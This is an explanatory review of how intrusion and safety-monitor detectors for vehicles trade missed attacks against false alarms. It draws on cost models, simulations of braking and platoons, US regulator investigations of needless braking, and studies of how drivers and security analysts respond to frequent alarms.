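Many researchers regard a miss as a worse error than a false alarm. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) describes this as the usual view and recommends assigning misses a higher cost. Ling and Sheng compare missing a terrorist carrying a bomb onto a flight with searching an innocent passenger. The argument is strong for cars, where a miss may kill someone and a false alarm may take only a moment's attention. A second check can also discard false alarms, but it cannot recover an attack that the first detector missed.

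The first reason to limit false alarms is their number, which was Axelsson's concern about computer networks. In a car, a false alarm can also be dangerous if the car responds automatically. An emergency landing system for drones illustrates this danger. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor that rejects landing zones that look unsafe. It removed about 80 percent of the hazard when they counted only the unsafe zones it caught, but about a third when they compared where the drone would actually land, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left no other safe place to go.

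An invented example shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a death costs 10 million dollars and each missed window has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, so a miss costs 10,000 dollars. Suppose also that either of two responses would prevent this harm completely. Leaving a slightly longer gap to the car ahead costs a tenth of a cent. Braking hard on a motorway has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing someone, so it costs 10 dollars. The cheapest choice among the two detectors and no detector is then:

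| Base rate | Longer gap (ratio 10,000,000) | Hard braking (ratio 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | ACC detector | Quieter detector |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | ACC detector | No detector |

The value of a life is the same in all four cases, but the response and the frequency of attacks differ. People who put recall first usually have in mind a response that has minor consequences when the alarm is false, while people who put limiting false alarms first usually have in mind one with serious consequences. If the car will brake or hand control back to the driver, limiting false alarms should come first at any plausible base rate. A carmaker could also set a separate threshold for each response, so that the car increases its following distance on weak evidence and brakes only on strong evidence.

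### Measures for a detector in use

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, recommend judging detectors by expected cost and reject both the ROC area and the false-alarm rate alone as measures. Their calculation includes the option of ignoring the detector. They applied it to a simulated Air Force network with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, a base rate of about 1 in 15,000, and assumed that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. For one detector, the best available setting had a recall of only 0.72 and a false-positive rate of 0.015 percent. Its expected cost per session was 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm, compared with 0.033 times without a detector.

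With the same base rate and cost ratio, acting on every alarm from the ACC detector would cost 0.28 per window, more than eight times as much as ignoring them. The comparison is rough because a network session and a driving window are different units, but it shows that a detector with a recall of 0.72 can be worth having when one with a recall of 1.00 is not.

Expected cost counts an attack as either caught or missed. Ulvila and Gaffney acknowledge that their model assumes an immediate and effective response. In a moving car, the detection delay and the time between false alarms also matter. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes how a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *CASAD* (2019) reports this trade-off for a detector on the CAN bus, and *OT-DETECT* (2026) derives guarantees for both detection delay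 and false alarms.

*Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid* (2018) measures the average time until a detector raises its first alarm when no attack ever happens. If errors are independent and an attack starts at the beginning of a window, the two detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | Average time to a false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| ACC detector, 2 s | 7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
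| Quieter detector | 3.7 minutes | 2.2 seconds |

By this measure, the ACC detector gains a fifth of a second and loses more than three and a half minutes. The detector with fewer false alarms still raises 16 an hour, which is too many if each one triggers a response the driver would notice.

The smart-grid paper also counts an attack as missed if the detector raises no alarm within ten time steps. Recall then depends on the deadline. TRACER took 8.7 seconds on average to detect a frozen speed reading, so with a five-second deadline its recall for that attack would probably be much lower.

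All these measures depend on which attacks the researchers test. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) launched several random attacks on a water treatment plant built for research, and one of their detectors caught all of them. They took this as a sign that such attacks are too easy to detect. The random disturbances of the ACC cars may also have been too easy.

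Urbina and colleagues instead propose assuming that the attacker knows the detector and always stays just below its threshold. They measure how much damage this attacker can do and compare it with the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it limits the damage more while raising false alarms equally often. For a car, the damage could be how far an undetected attacker can shrink the gap to the car ahead.

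By this measure, detectors that accumulate evidence did better than detectors that judge each reading separately. One common method keeps a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + |d| − δ)

Here d is the difference between the expected and the actual reading, and δ is an allowance slightly larger than the usual difference. Suppose the usual difference is 1, δ is 1.5 and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 4.5. An attack that raises the difference to 2.5 adds 1 to S with each reading and sets off the alarm at the fifth. A detector that responds only to single differences above 3 would not detect this attack. When Urbina and colleagues took over a pump in the water plant, only the detector with a running total raised an alarm, although they had set both detectors to the same false-alarm probability.

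Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for safety monitors, which are programs that watch another system for dangerous errors. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is how much the monitor keeps the system from doing its job. In the simplest case, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, safety gain is br, residual hazard is b(1 − r) and availability cost is (1 − b)f. For the ACC detector at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they are 0.0001, 0 and 0.28.

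The measures become more informative when they include what the car does after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with automatic emergency braking and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times, mostly with disturbances such as rain or glare in the camera image. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if objects appeared implausibly suddenly. They then evaluated the same monitor in two ways:

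| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single images, the monitor handled three-quarters of the errors with few false alarms. On the road, it prevented half the accidents but cut driving time by 80 percent, mainly because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on after a few seconds, so 80 percent is probably too pessimistic, but the false-positive rate per image or window is clearly a poor measure of how much driving time is lost.

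*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to a monitor for a car's perception system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses them to test several monitors together on a system that helps aircraft find the runway. The monitors correctly rejected about half the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

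### An order for reading the scores

A reader can read a new detector's scores in the following order, using the timing detector that Blevins and colleagues tested on ROAD as the example.

1. **Unit and base rate of the test.** The detector judges single frames, and 3.9 percent of the test frames were attacks.
2. **Recall, together with delay.** It caught 99.2 percent of attack frames. It needs only six frames with the same identifier, which takes about a quarter of a second if they normally arrive 20 times a second. All the attacks added frames to the bus, so the recall does not apply to masquerade attacks.
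3. **False alarms per hour.** There were about 4,200, which rules out any response that a driver would notice.
4. **Precision on the road.** The false-positive rate is about 0.057 percent. If 1 frame in 10,000 were an attack, precision would fall from 98.6 percent in the test to about 15 percent, and at one in a million it would be about 0.2 percent.
5. **F1 and accuracy, against trivial baselines.** F1 is 0.99, compared with 0.07 for a constant alarm. Accuracy is 99.9 percent, compared with 96.1 percent for silence. The detector has clearly learned something, but these scores cannot show whether it is fit for use.
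6. **Cost.** If each false alarm cost one cent, they would cost 42 dollars per hour of driving. The detector would be worth using only if it prevented more than 42 dollars' worth of harm in an average hour.

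## Control studies and road incidents: what a false alarm does to traffic

A carmaker can connect a detector to almost anything, from a log file to the brakes. The table lists six possible responses, roughly from least to most harmful when the alarm is false.

| Response | What a false alarm does | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Adds a record that someone may read later | At once |
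| Warn the driver | Draws the driver's eyes to the dashboard | After a few seconds |
| Widen the gap | Makes the car drop back a little | When the alarm clears |
| Hand over to the driver | Gives the driver control at short notice | When the driver turns the system back on |
| Stop | Forces the cars behind to brake or go round | When something releases the brakes |
| Exclude the car from the message network | Makes other vehicles ignore its messages | After the car enrols again |

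Exclusion doesn't stop traffic, but it comes last because it is the hardest to undo.

A response that hardly matters for one car can reduce a lane's capacity if many cars make it at once. In the model that Li and colleagues used, an ACC car travelling at 30 metres per second has a target gap of 72 metres. Raising its time gap from 2.2 to 3 seconds increases that to 96 metres. If every car did this, and each were 5 metres long, a full lane would carry about 1,070 cars an hour instead of 1,400.

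*REACT* (2024) describes a system that chooses a response automatically. It rules out responses the car cannot carry out, such as switching to a backup sensor it does not have, then picks the best of the rest. After a set time, it runs the detector again to check whether the response worked. This could quickly end the response to a brief false alarm, but not if ordinary traffic keeps setting off the detector. The paper warns that the system could repeat this loop endlessly without a stopping rule.

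*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a design that keeps the car moving after an alarm. When the detector flags a software module, a backup module that engineers have already verified takes control. A false alarm then does almost no harm, provided the backup drives as well as the original. Switching modules helps less if an attacker has falsified a sensor that both modules read.

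### A detector connected to the brakes

Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, connect a detector directly to the brakes of an ACC car. Their ACC calculates a safe distance to the car ahead:

d_safe = hv + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, h is a headway time of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, and a is a comfortable braking rate of about 3.4 metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. At 30 metres per second with h = 2, the two terms are 60 and 132 metres, or 192 metres in total.

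The attacker sends false readings of the car's own speed over the CAN bus. Many controllers smooth such readings with a Kalman filter, which moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.3, the estimate is 18 metres per second and the gap is 100 metres, which is safe at speeds up to about 20 metres per second. An attacker would have to report about 25 metres per second to push the estimate past that limit with one false reading, but could do it in four readings by reporting 21 each time. The filter is good at removing random noise but not a small error that is always in the same direction.

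In the simulation, this attack shrinks the gap almost to zero. This is surprising, because a car that overestimates its speed also overestimates the distance it needs, so by the paper's formulas it should slow down. Ben Othmane and colleagues do not explain why the simulated car closes in on the one ahead instead.

Their remedy is a new control law:

u = S × (−a) + (1 − S) × u_ACC

where u is the acceleration the car applies, u_ACC is what the normal controller would choose, and S is 1 if the detector has raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. With S = 1, the car ignores the normal controller and brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared or more. The researchers considered falling back on the last trustworthy speed reading, but rejected this because an attacker can send false readings faster than the real sensor sends true ones. The alarm also latches, which means that S stays at 1 after the first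 alarm.

They prove that this car cannot hit the one ahead. The proof has two steps:

1. The car starts at least d_safe behind the car ahead, and the detector raises the alarm within h seconds of the start of the attack. In that time, the car uses up at most the first part of d_safe. If detection takes 1.5 seconds at 30 metres per second, the car covers 45 of its 192 metres and has 147 left.
2. The car needs 132 metres to stop, so it stops in time. The calculation ignores any distance that the car ahead covers, so it holds even if that car stops almost instantly.

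The proof assumes that the detector is 100 percent accurate. Ben Othmane and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not fully realistic" and note that papers commonly report accuracies of 0.97 to 0.99. The assumed starting gap of 192 metres is at least as doubtful, because the ACC settings that Li and colleagues used give only 72 metres at 30 metres per second.

The simulation contains only two cars, the one under attack and the one ahead. With the detector on, the gap between them grows steadily after the alarm, which the researchers take as a sign that the collision risk has gone. The gap would also grow after a false alarm, because the rear car brakes while the one ahead drives on. The danger would then come from traffic behind, which the simulation doesn't include.

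Ben Othmane and colleagues also varied the detector's accuracy from 0.1 to 1.0 and plotted the time until a crash, in runs of up to 1,000 steps. The car lasted longer with a more accurate detector, and the improvement was largest above an accuracy of about 0.95. The plot shows one run per setting, although the researchers found little variation across repeated runs. They did not count false stops, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored perfectly on this measure too.

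False stops would be common even at the accuracies they cite. Suppose a detector with an accuracy of 0.99 flags 1 percent of normal samples and judges one sample per step. If the errors are independent, the car makes its first false stop after 100 steps on average, and its chance of completing 1,000 normal steps without a false stop is about 1 in 23,000.

The latch also makes high recall less valuable. After one correct alarm the car keeps braking, so the detector can miss many attacked samples as long as it catches one within h seconds. A detector that classifies ten samples a second, with an independent 50% chance of catching each attacked one, would almost certainly raise the alarm within 1.5 seconds. One false alarm is also enough to stop the car, however many normal samples the detector labels correctly afterwards. A carmaker that uses a latch should therefore accept lower recall per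 sample in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### One false stop, step by step

Connecting Li and colleagues' detector to this control law illustrates how the detector's false-positive rate could affect motorway traffic. The two come from separate studies, and nobody has tested them together.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared stops in 30/3.4, or 8.8, seconds and covers 30²/(2 × 3.4), or 132, metres. Twenty seconds of driving contain ten 2-second windows. If the detector flags 28 percent of normal windows independently, the chance that it flags none of the ten is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4 percent. The car would therefore begin a false stop in about 96 percent of normal 20-second stretches. The chance of driving for a full minute without a false stop would be about 1 in 19,000. If false alarms came in clusters, the quiet periods between them would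 be longer, but a single false alarm would still be enough to stop the car if the alarm latches.

Whether a false stop causes a crash depends on the driver behind. At this speed, the human drivers in the ring simulation would follow at 41 metres. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds must brake at about 3.5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which is firm but well within a car's ability on a dry road. A driver who looks up after 3 seconds must brake at about 5.4, which may be close to the limit on a wet road. On snow, even 3.5 is usually impossible. A single false stop will therefore seldom cause a crash, but a car that stops every few minutes will eventually stop in front of a distracted driver.

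The car then stands still in a motorway lane. The control law has no rule for releasing the brakes and no term that lets the driver override it.

A link between alarms and brakes also gives an attacker a reason to provoke alarms on purpose.

### Dissolving a platoon

A milder response worked well in simulated platoons. Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno, in *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks*, simulated lines of 4, 8 and 16 vehicles on a motorway at about 100 kilometres per hour. The vehicles drive about 15 metres apart, which is safe only while the messages from the vehicle in front are reliable. Each vehicle sends ten messages a second, and the detector checks them in groups of five, so it makes a decision every half-second.

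A single flagged group dissolves the platoon. The vehicle that raised the alarm broadcasts a warning, and the others repeat it. All of them widen their gaps, and once the gaps are safe, they switch to ordinary ACC, which relies on each vehicle's own sensors. In the example that Franceschini and colleagues plot, the gaps grow to about 35 metres in roughly 23 seconds, and no vehicle stops.

The 19,200 simulations covered eight kinds of false message, and half of the simulations used this protocol. The protocol reduced the share of simulations with a collision from 58 to 2 percent. The remaining collisions came from attacks that replay another vehicle's messages, which the detector missed or caught too late in some runs.

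A false alarm would do little harm. Each vehicle drops back by 20 metres, so the last in a platoon of four arrives about 2 seconds later and the last in a platoon of 16 about 11 seconds later. The platoon also loses the energy savings and road space that it gained from driving close together. To limit false alarms, Franceschini and colleagues trained the detector on twice as many genuine message groups as examples of each kind of attack, so that it would be slightly more likely to accept a message as genuine.

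The detector raised no false alarms in these simulations, but it had mislabelled 1.1 percent of genuine samples in an earlier test on VeReMi. At that rate, one vehicle would raise a false alarm every 45 seconds on average. A platoon of 16, in which 15 vehicles each check the one in front, would last about 3 seconds before a false alarm broke it up.

The difference is too large to be due to chance. The false messages began between 15 and 30 seconds into each run, so the 9,600 runs with the protocol contain about 60 hours of normal platoon driving. If those hours were independent, the upper limit on the rate would be one false alarm in 20 hours. But every run repeats the same manoeuvre, in which the leader gently speeds up and slows down every ten seconds. The VeReMi traffic comes from a city, with junctions and queues. The false-alarm rate on a motorway with lane changes, roadworks and cars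 that cut into the platoon would probably fall between the two.

### Withdrawing a vehicle's credentials

Vehicles that receive suspicious messages can also report the sender, which may then lose the right to take part in the network. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe a design for the United States, intended to serve 300 million vehicles. Each vehicle backs its signature with a digital certificate, which it changes often, for example every five minutes, to make tracking difficult. Withdrawing a vehicle's credentials takes four steps:

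1. A vehicle sends a report that contains the suspicious messages, their certificates and its own signature.
2. A registration authority shuffles the reports from many vehicles before passing them on, which hides the route of the vehicle that sent each one.
3. A misbehaviour authority looks for patterns in the reports. It asks two other bodies for the information it needs to tell whether different certificates belong to the same device.
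4. If the investigation confirms misbehaviour, the authority puts the device on a revocation list. Other vehicles then reject its messages, and the registration authority refuses it new certificates.

An honest vehicle has some protection, since no organisation can identify a device alone. Brecht and colleagues recommend that the misbehaviour authority prove that each request is its own, for example with a signature. They also recommend that the other bodies limit how many requests they answer and how much they reveal, and that auditors regularly check the logs. Messages are also signed, so a malicious reporter cannot invent one from an honest car without that car's secret key.

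These safeguards work better against spying and forgery than against detector errors. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle reports that it is 3 metres to the left of its true position, in the path of oncoming traffic. A car whose satellite signal bounces off tall buildings could send similar messages. The system opens an investigation as more vehicles report the same sender, but the reports may not be independent evidence. If 100 nearby vehicles run the same detector on the same broadcast, they will tend to produce the same error. Brecht and colleagues leave the detection methods to other projects, so their design does not specify how much evidence is enough.

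A mistaken revocation is also hard to correct. The 2018 design had no way to undo a revocation, so a revoked device had to repeat its initial enrolment, which the paper compares to a factory reset. Until then, the car can still drive, but nearby cars ignore its warnings.

Mistaken revocations could also weaken protection against real attackers. The designers assume that every device can store at least 10,000 entries from the revocation list. If the system wrongly revoked 1 vehicle in 10,000, the list would contain 30,000 honest vehicles, three times what the smallest devices can hold. The designers intend to label entries by priority so that each device keeps the most important ones, but a detector that misclassifies honest vehicles as attackers may also give their entries high priority.

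Brecht and colleagues concluded that an attack on the credential system would not directly endanger lives, because the messages only trigger warnings to drivers and cannot control a car. They worried most that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. Their conclusion about safety would not extend to the platoons that Franceschini and colleagues simulated, where messages do control the vehicles.

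*A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (Tesei, Lattuca and colleagues, 2020) reports that European standards had no method for revoking a vehicle's certificates. The authorities could only refuse to issue new ones, and because vehicles could load certificates three months in advance, a vehicle known to be misbehaving could remain trusted for that long. Tesei and colleagues regard this gap as dangerous, and it is when the vehicle is a real attacker, but it would also give time to find and correct a mistake before an honest vehicle lost anything. They propose recording revocations in a shared ledger, where every participant could check when a vehicle lost its credentials but not whether the revocation was justified.

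### Needless braking on real roads

Investigations of cars that brake for no apparent reason offer the closest evidence from real roads. This is only an analogy, because the alarms came from driver-assistance systems rather than intrusion detectors, but the drivers behind likewise see a car slow down on a clear road.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened two such investigations in February 2022. One concerned Tesla cars that slowed down while cruise control or a more advanced driving system was on. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla (NHTSA, 2026). The other concerned automatic emergency braking in Honda Accords and CR-Vs. It began with 1.7 million vehicles, 278 complaints and 6 alleged crashes (NHTSA, 2022), and covered about 3 million vehicles when NHTSA upgraded it in April 2024 (Carrier Management,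 2024). NHTSA (2025) describes a similar investigation of two other Honda models.

| Vehicles and date of the figures | Number of vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | All reports, without duplicates | Alleged crashes | Injury incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, June 2026 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, April 2024 | about 3 million | 1,294 | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
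| Honda Insight and Passport, January 2025 | 295,125 | 106 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

(The file on the Insight and Passport gives both injury figures.)

In the Accord and CR-V investigation, about 1 report in 60 alleged a crash. At that rate, the 25,900 Tesla reports would have included more than 400 crashes, but there were none. Differences in reporting may explain part of this, since owners are more likely to report needless braking when it ends in a crash, and manufacturers collect field data in different ways. The braking also differed. The Honda complaints concern emergency braking, which is meant to slow a car as hard as necessary. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over 1 to 3 seconds and did not stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it.

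A loss of 15 miles per hour in 2 seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, the same as in the control law that Ben Othmane and colleagues propose. The Tesla record therefore suggests that such braking is usually harmless when it is brief and the driver can cancel it, neither of which is true with a latched alarm.

The regulator counted 93 injury incidents but only 47 alleged crashes in the Accord and CR-V reports, so at least 46 of the injury incidents involved no alleged crash. Sudden braking can presumably hurt the people inside the car even without a crash.

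NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed the Tesla investigation, but added that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed. Complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 that addressed the braking. Complaints also rose around recalls and news reports, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked.

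None of the files gives the total number of needless braking events, so nobody can calculate the chance of a crash per event. With no crashes in 25,900 reports, the 95 percent upper limit is about 1 crash per 8,600 reported events, and the true rate may be far lower. Even a very low risk per event can add up to regular crashes if a detector raises false alarms all the time. If its errors were independent, the ACC detector would produce 363 separate false alarms an hour. If each one caused a brief slowdown, and only one slowdown in 10 million led to a crash, a fleet of 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would still have about four such crashes every day.

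Workshops may also struggle to find the cause of a false alarm. Many Honda owners told the regulator that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. Honda suggested that some customers had an "inadequate understanding" of the system. A carmaker that connects a detector to the brakes would need to save the data recorded before each alarm to settle such disputes.

US rules for automatic emergency braking include tests for false activations. Under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which the regulator adopted in 2024, a car has to drive over a steel plate, and between two parked cars, at 80 kilometres per hour. The system may not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more in either test. A car that braked at 3.4 metres per second squared because of a false alarm would fail.

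These tests cover two situations known to confuse sensors. They can rule out a system that brakes for every steel plate, but they give almost no indication of how often a car will brake needlessly in a year of ordinary driving. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026, announces a proposal to delay the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency has asked for data on false-positive braking and on the safety risks of unexpected braking.

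### Robotaxis that stop and wait

Robotaxis can already request help from a remote worker when their software is uncertain, but this worked badly during a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came at once that some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

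This is again an analogy, because the cars correctly detected that something was wrong, and no detector mistook normal traffic for an attack. But one cause affected many cars at once, which can also happen with false alarms across a fleet.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis, each with a detector that raises one false alarm per 100 hours, and a remote worker needs 30 seconds to check an alarm. The fleet produces ten false alarms an hour, which take up five minutes of one worker's time. If a power cut then sets off alarms in half the cars within a minute, that worker has 500 to check, and the last car waits more than four hours. Keeping the longest wait to five minutes would take about 50 workers, who would have almost nothing to do on a normal day. At the ACC detector's rate of 363 false alarms an hour, each car would need three remote workers even without a power cut.

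### The cost of a blocked lane

The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, estimates that when a stopped car or other incident blocks one lane of a three-lane motorway, only about 49 percent of the road's capacity remains. Capacity falls by more than the blocked lane's one-third share because drivers in the open lanes slow down to merge or to look.

Suppose the motorway can carry 6,000 cars an hour, 4,500 an hour are using it, and a false alarm stops one car for ten minutes:

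1. While the lane is blocked, 2,940 cars an hour can pass, so the queue grows by 1,560 an hour. After ten minutes, it contains 260 cars.
2. When the lane opens, 6,000 cars an hour can pass and 4,500 arrive, so the queue shrinks by 1,500 an hour. It takes another 10.4 minutes to clear.
3. The queue averages 130 cars over 20.4 minutes, which adds up to about 44 hours of delay.

At an assumed 20 dollars per hour of delay, the false stop costs about 880 dollars, even if nobody crashes. At night, when fewer than 2,940 cars an hour use the road, it would cause no queue.

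The delay grows with the square of the time the lane is blocked. If the car moves off after two minutes instead of ten, other drivers lose a total of 1.8 hours, worth about 35 dollars. In the invented example from the previous section, a missed window cost 10,000 dollars. That is about 11 times the 880-dollar cost of a ten-minute false stop, and at that ratio using no detector is cheaper than using either the ACC detector or the quieter one, even if 1 window in 10,000 contains an attack. With a two-minute stop, the ratio is about 280, and the quieter detector is the cheapest choice.

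## Studies of people: how drivers and analysts respond to frequent false alarms

A single false warning distracts a driver briefly, but a long series of them can change how the driver responds to a real one. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) discussed this problem for collision-warning systems in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They noted that practical constraints make perfect detection difficult, and that people had come to dislike false alarms from other technologies. Because collisions, like attacks, are rare, most warnings can be false even if the sensors are good.

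Papers on detectors often assume that too many false positives will lead operators to ignore the system. Negi, Jelassi and colleagues say so in *A LSTM Approach to Detection of Autonomous Vehicle Hijacking* but cite no experiment. At one threshold, their detector had a recall of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of 50 percent.

### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Psychologists distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no action while the alarm is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a detector has near-perfect recall, a driver has good reason to trust its silence, however often it raises false alarms.

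Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). Each student tracked a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Over 80 trials of 30 seconds, the gauge left its safe range 40 times, and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible. One group had no help. In the other three, a recorded voice announced these failures. It made no errors in one group, 32 false alarms in another, and 32 misses in the third. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

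Both imperfect aids were right 60 percent of the time. The aid with false alarms had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.71, almost the same as the scores of the autoencoder that Li and colleagues tested in simulated traffic. The aid with misses had an F1 of 0.33.

The table shows how well the students did with each aid. The combined rates are calculated from how often the students agreed with it.

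| Aid | Recall, aid alone | False-positive rate, aid alone | Recall, student with aid | False-positive rate, student with aid | Time to respond to a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0% | 0.96 | 7% | 0.41 s |
| With false alarms | 1.00 | 80% | 0.93 | 30% | 1.69 s |
| With misses | 0.20 | 0% | 0.96 | 18% | 0.37 s |

Students with the false-alarm aid still responded to 93 percent of real alarms, but they took four times as long as students with the perfect aid. They were also slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. Dixon and colleagues think the students with the false-alarm aid were checking the gauge before they responded.

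The students whose aid gave false alarms also relied on it less. The researchers measured joystick errors only in the part of each trial before any alarm or failure, when the students could safely have ignored the gauge. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm aid, 98 with a perfect aid and 131 with no aid, although the paper appears to have swapped the last two figures. The students with the false-alarm aid apparently kept looking at the gauge, even though their aid never missed a failure. The average error was 182 with the aid that missed failures, but the difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance.

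Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Frequent alarms are distracting in themselves. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the aid is unreliable in general.

The students did worse with the aid that had the higher F1 score. But the groups had only eight students each, one of whom the researchers excluded, and failures occurred in half of the trials. The students could also read the gauge to catch most of the failures the aid missed. A driver usually can't see that a message on the CAN bus is false, so a miss would probably do more harm in a car under attack than in this experiment.

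### Alarms that drivers can understand

Two warning systems with the same precision and recall can affect drivers very differently. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) had 64 drivers use a simulator for about 27 minutes at 35 miles per hour. Sixteen drivers had no collision warnings, 16 had accurate ones, and the other 32 received 17 alarms each, of which 5 were for real dangers, a precision of 0.29.

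Half of these 32 drivers heard the 12 needless alarms during visible events that turned out to be harmless, such as a parking car that straightened up or a large vehicle that briefly drifted into the lane. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms. The other half heard the needless alarms 100 metres before or after such events, so the alarms seemed random.

Drivers braked for 82 percent of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by 3.35 metres per second on average, compared with 35 percent and 0.23 metres per second for the random ones. The kind of alarm had a very large effect on speed, accounting for about 70 percent of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.70).

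Some of this difference is unsurprising, because a driver may brake for a large vehicle in the lane even without an alarm. But drivers who received unnecessary alarms braked more often at these harmless events than drivers who saw the same events without an alarm.

The earlier alarms also affected how drivers handled real dangers. When a danger developed gradually, drivers who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than those with an accurate system. Drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. They also trusted their system most, at 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the one with random alarms.

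Half the drivers in each group also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen. Among these distracted drivers, all three warned groups, including the one with random alarms, released the accelerator sooner than the group with no warnings. In the one sudden emergency, at the end of the drive, the type of system made no significant difference. Collisions were rare and about equally common in every group, so the experiment does not show that false alarms caused crashes.

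*Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (Bliss and Acton, 2003) describes earlier experiments, the first with 70 participants. Lees and Lee cite it among several studies that link frequent false alarms to distrust, abrupt responses and more driving errors.

In a road test that Lees and Lee describe, 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with collision warnings on and had 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. The simulator's 12 false alarms in 27 minutes at 35 miles per hour work out to about 76 per 100 miles, or 170 times as many. The drivers on the road judged each warning by the situation rather than obeying every one or simply ignoring them. It is hard to know whether they would have kept doing so with the ACC detector, which could raise up to 363 separate false alarms an hour, nearly 14 times the rate in the simulator.

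A warning that only mentions a possible cyberattack would probably seem random to most drivers. If it showed that the measured gap had suddenly shrunk just after another car cut in, the driver could see why it appeared. That might preserve trust, but it could also lead to more needless braking, since drivers in the simulator often braked for alarms they understood.

### What security analysts count as false

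Organisations often employ analysts in security operations centres to check alarms from their computer networks. In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card data. A malware detector that Target had recently bought for 1.6 million dollars raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. A test of the detector's recall would have counted this attack as detected, even though staff did not act on the alarm.

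Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount the case and note that most centres avoid automatic responses because frequent false alarms have undermined trust in the tools. Of the 20 people they surveyed who work in such centres, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms and 2 disagreed. Opinion on missed attacks was almost evenly divided.

They then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of them in Britain. The 99 percent in the title is the estimate of one lead analyst, who added that "we still have to look at them". Estimates in the survey varied widely. One respondent said that 1 in 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

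The interviewed analysts also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. Many alarms are what one participant called benign triggers, where the rule correctly detects what it was written to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps. Another company sells a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a database command for deleting data, so every sale sets off an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the "99 percent" were benign triggers.

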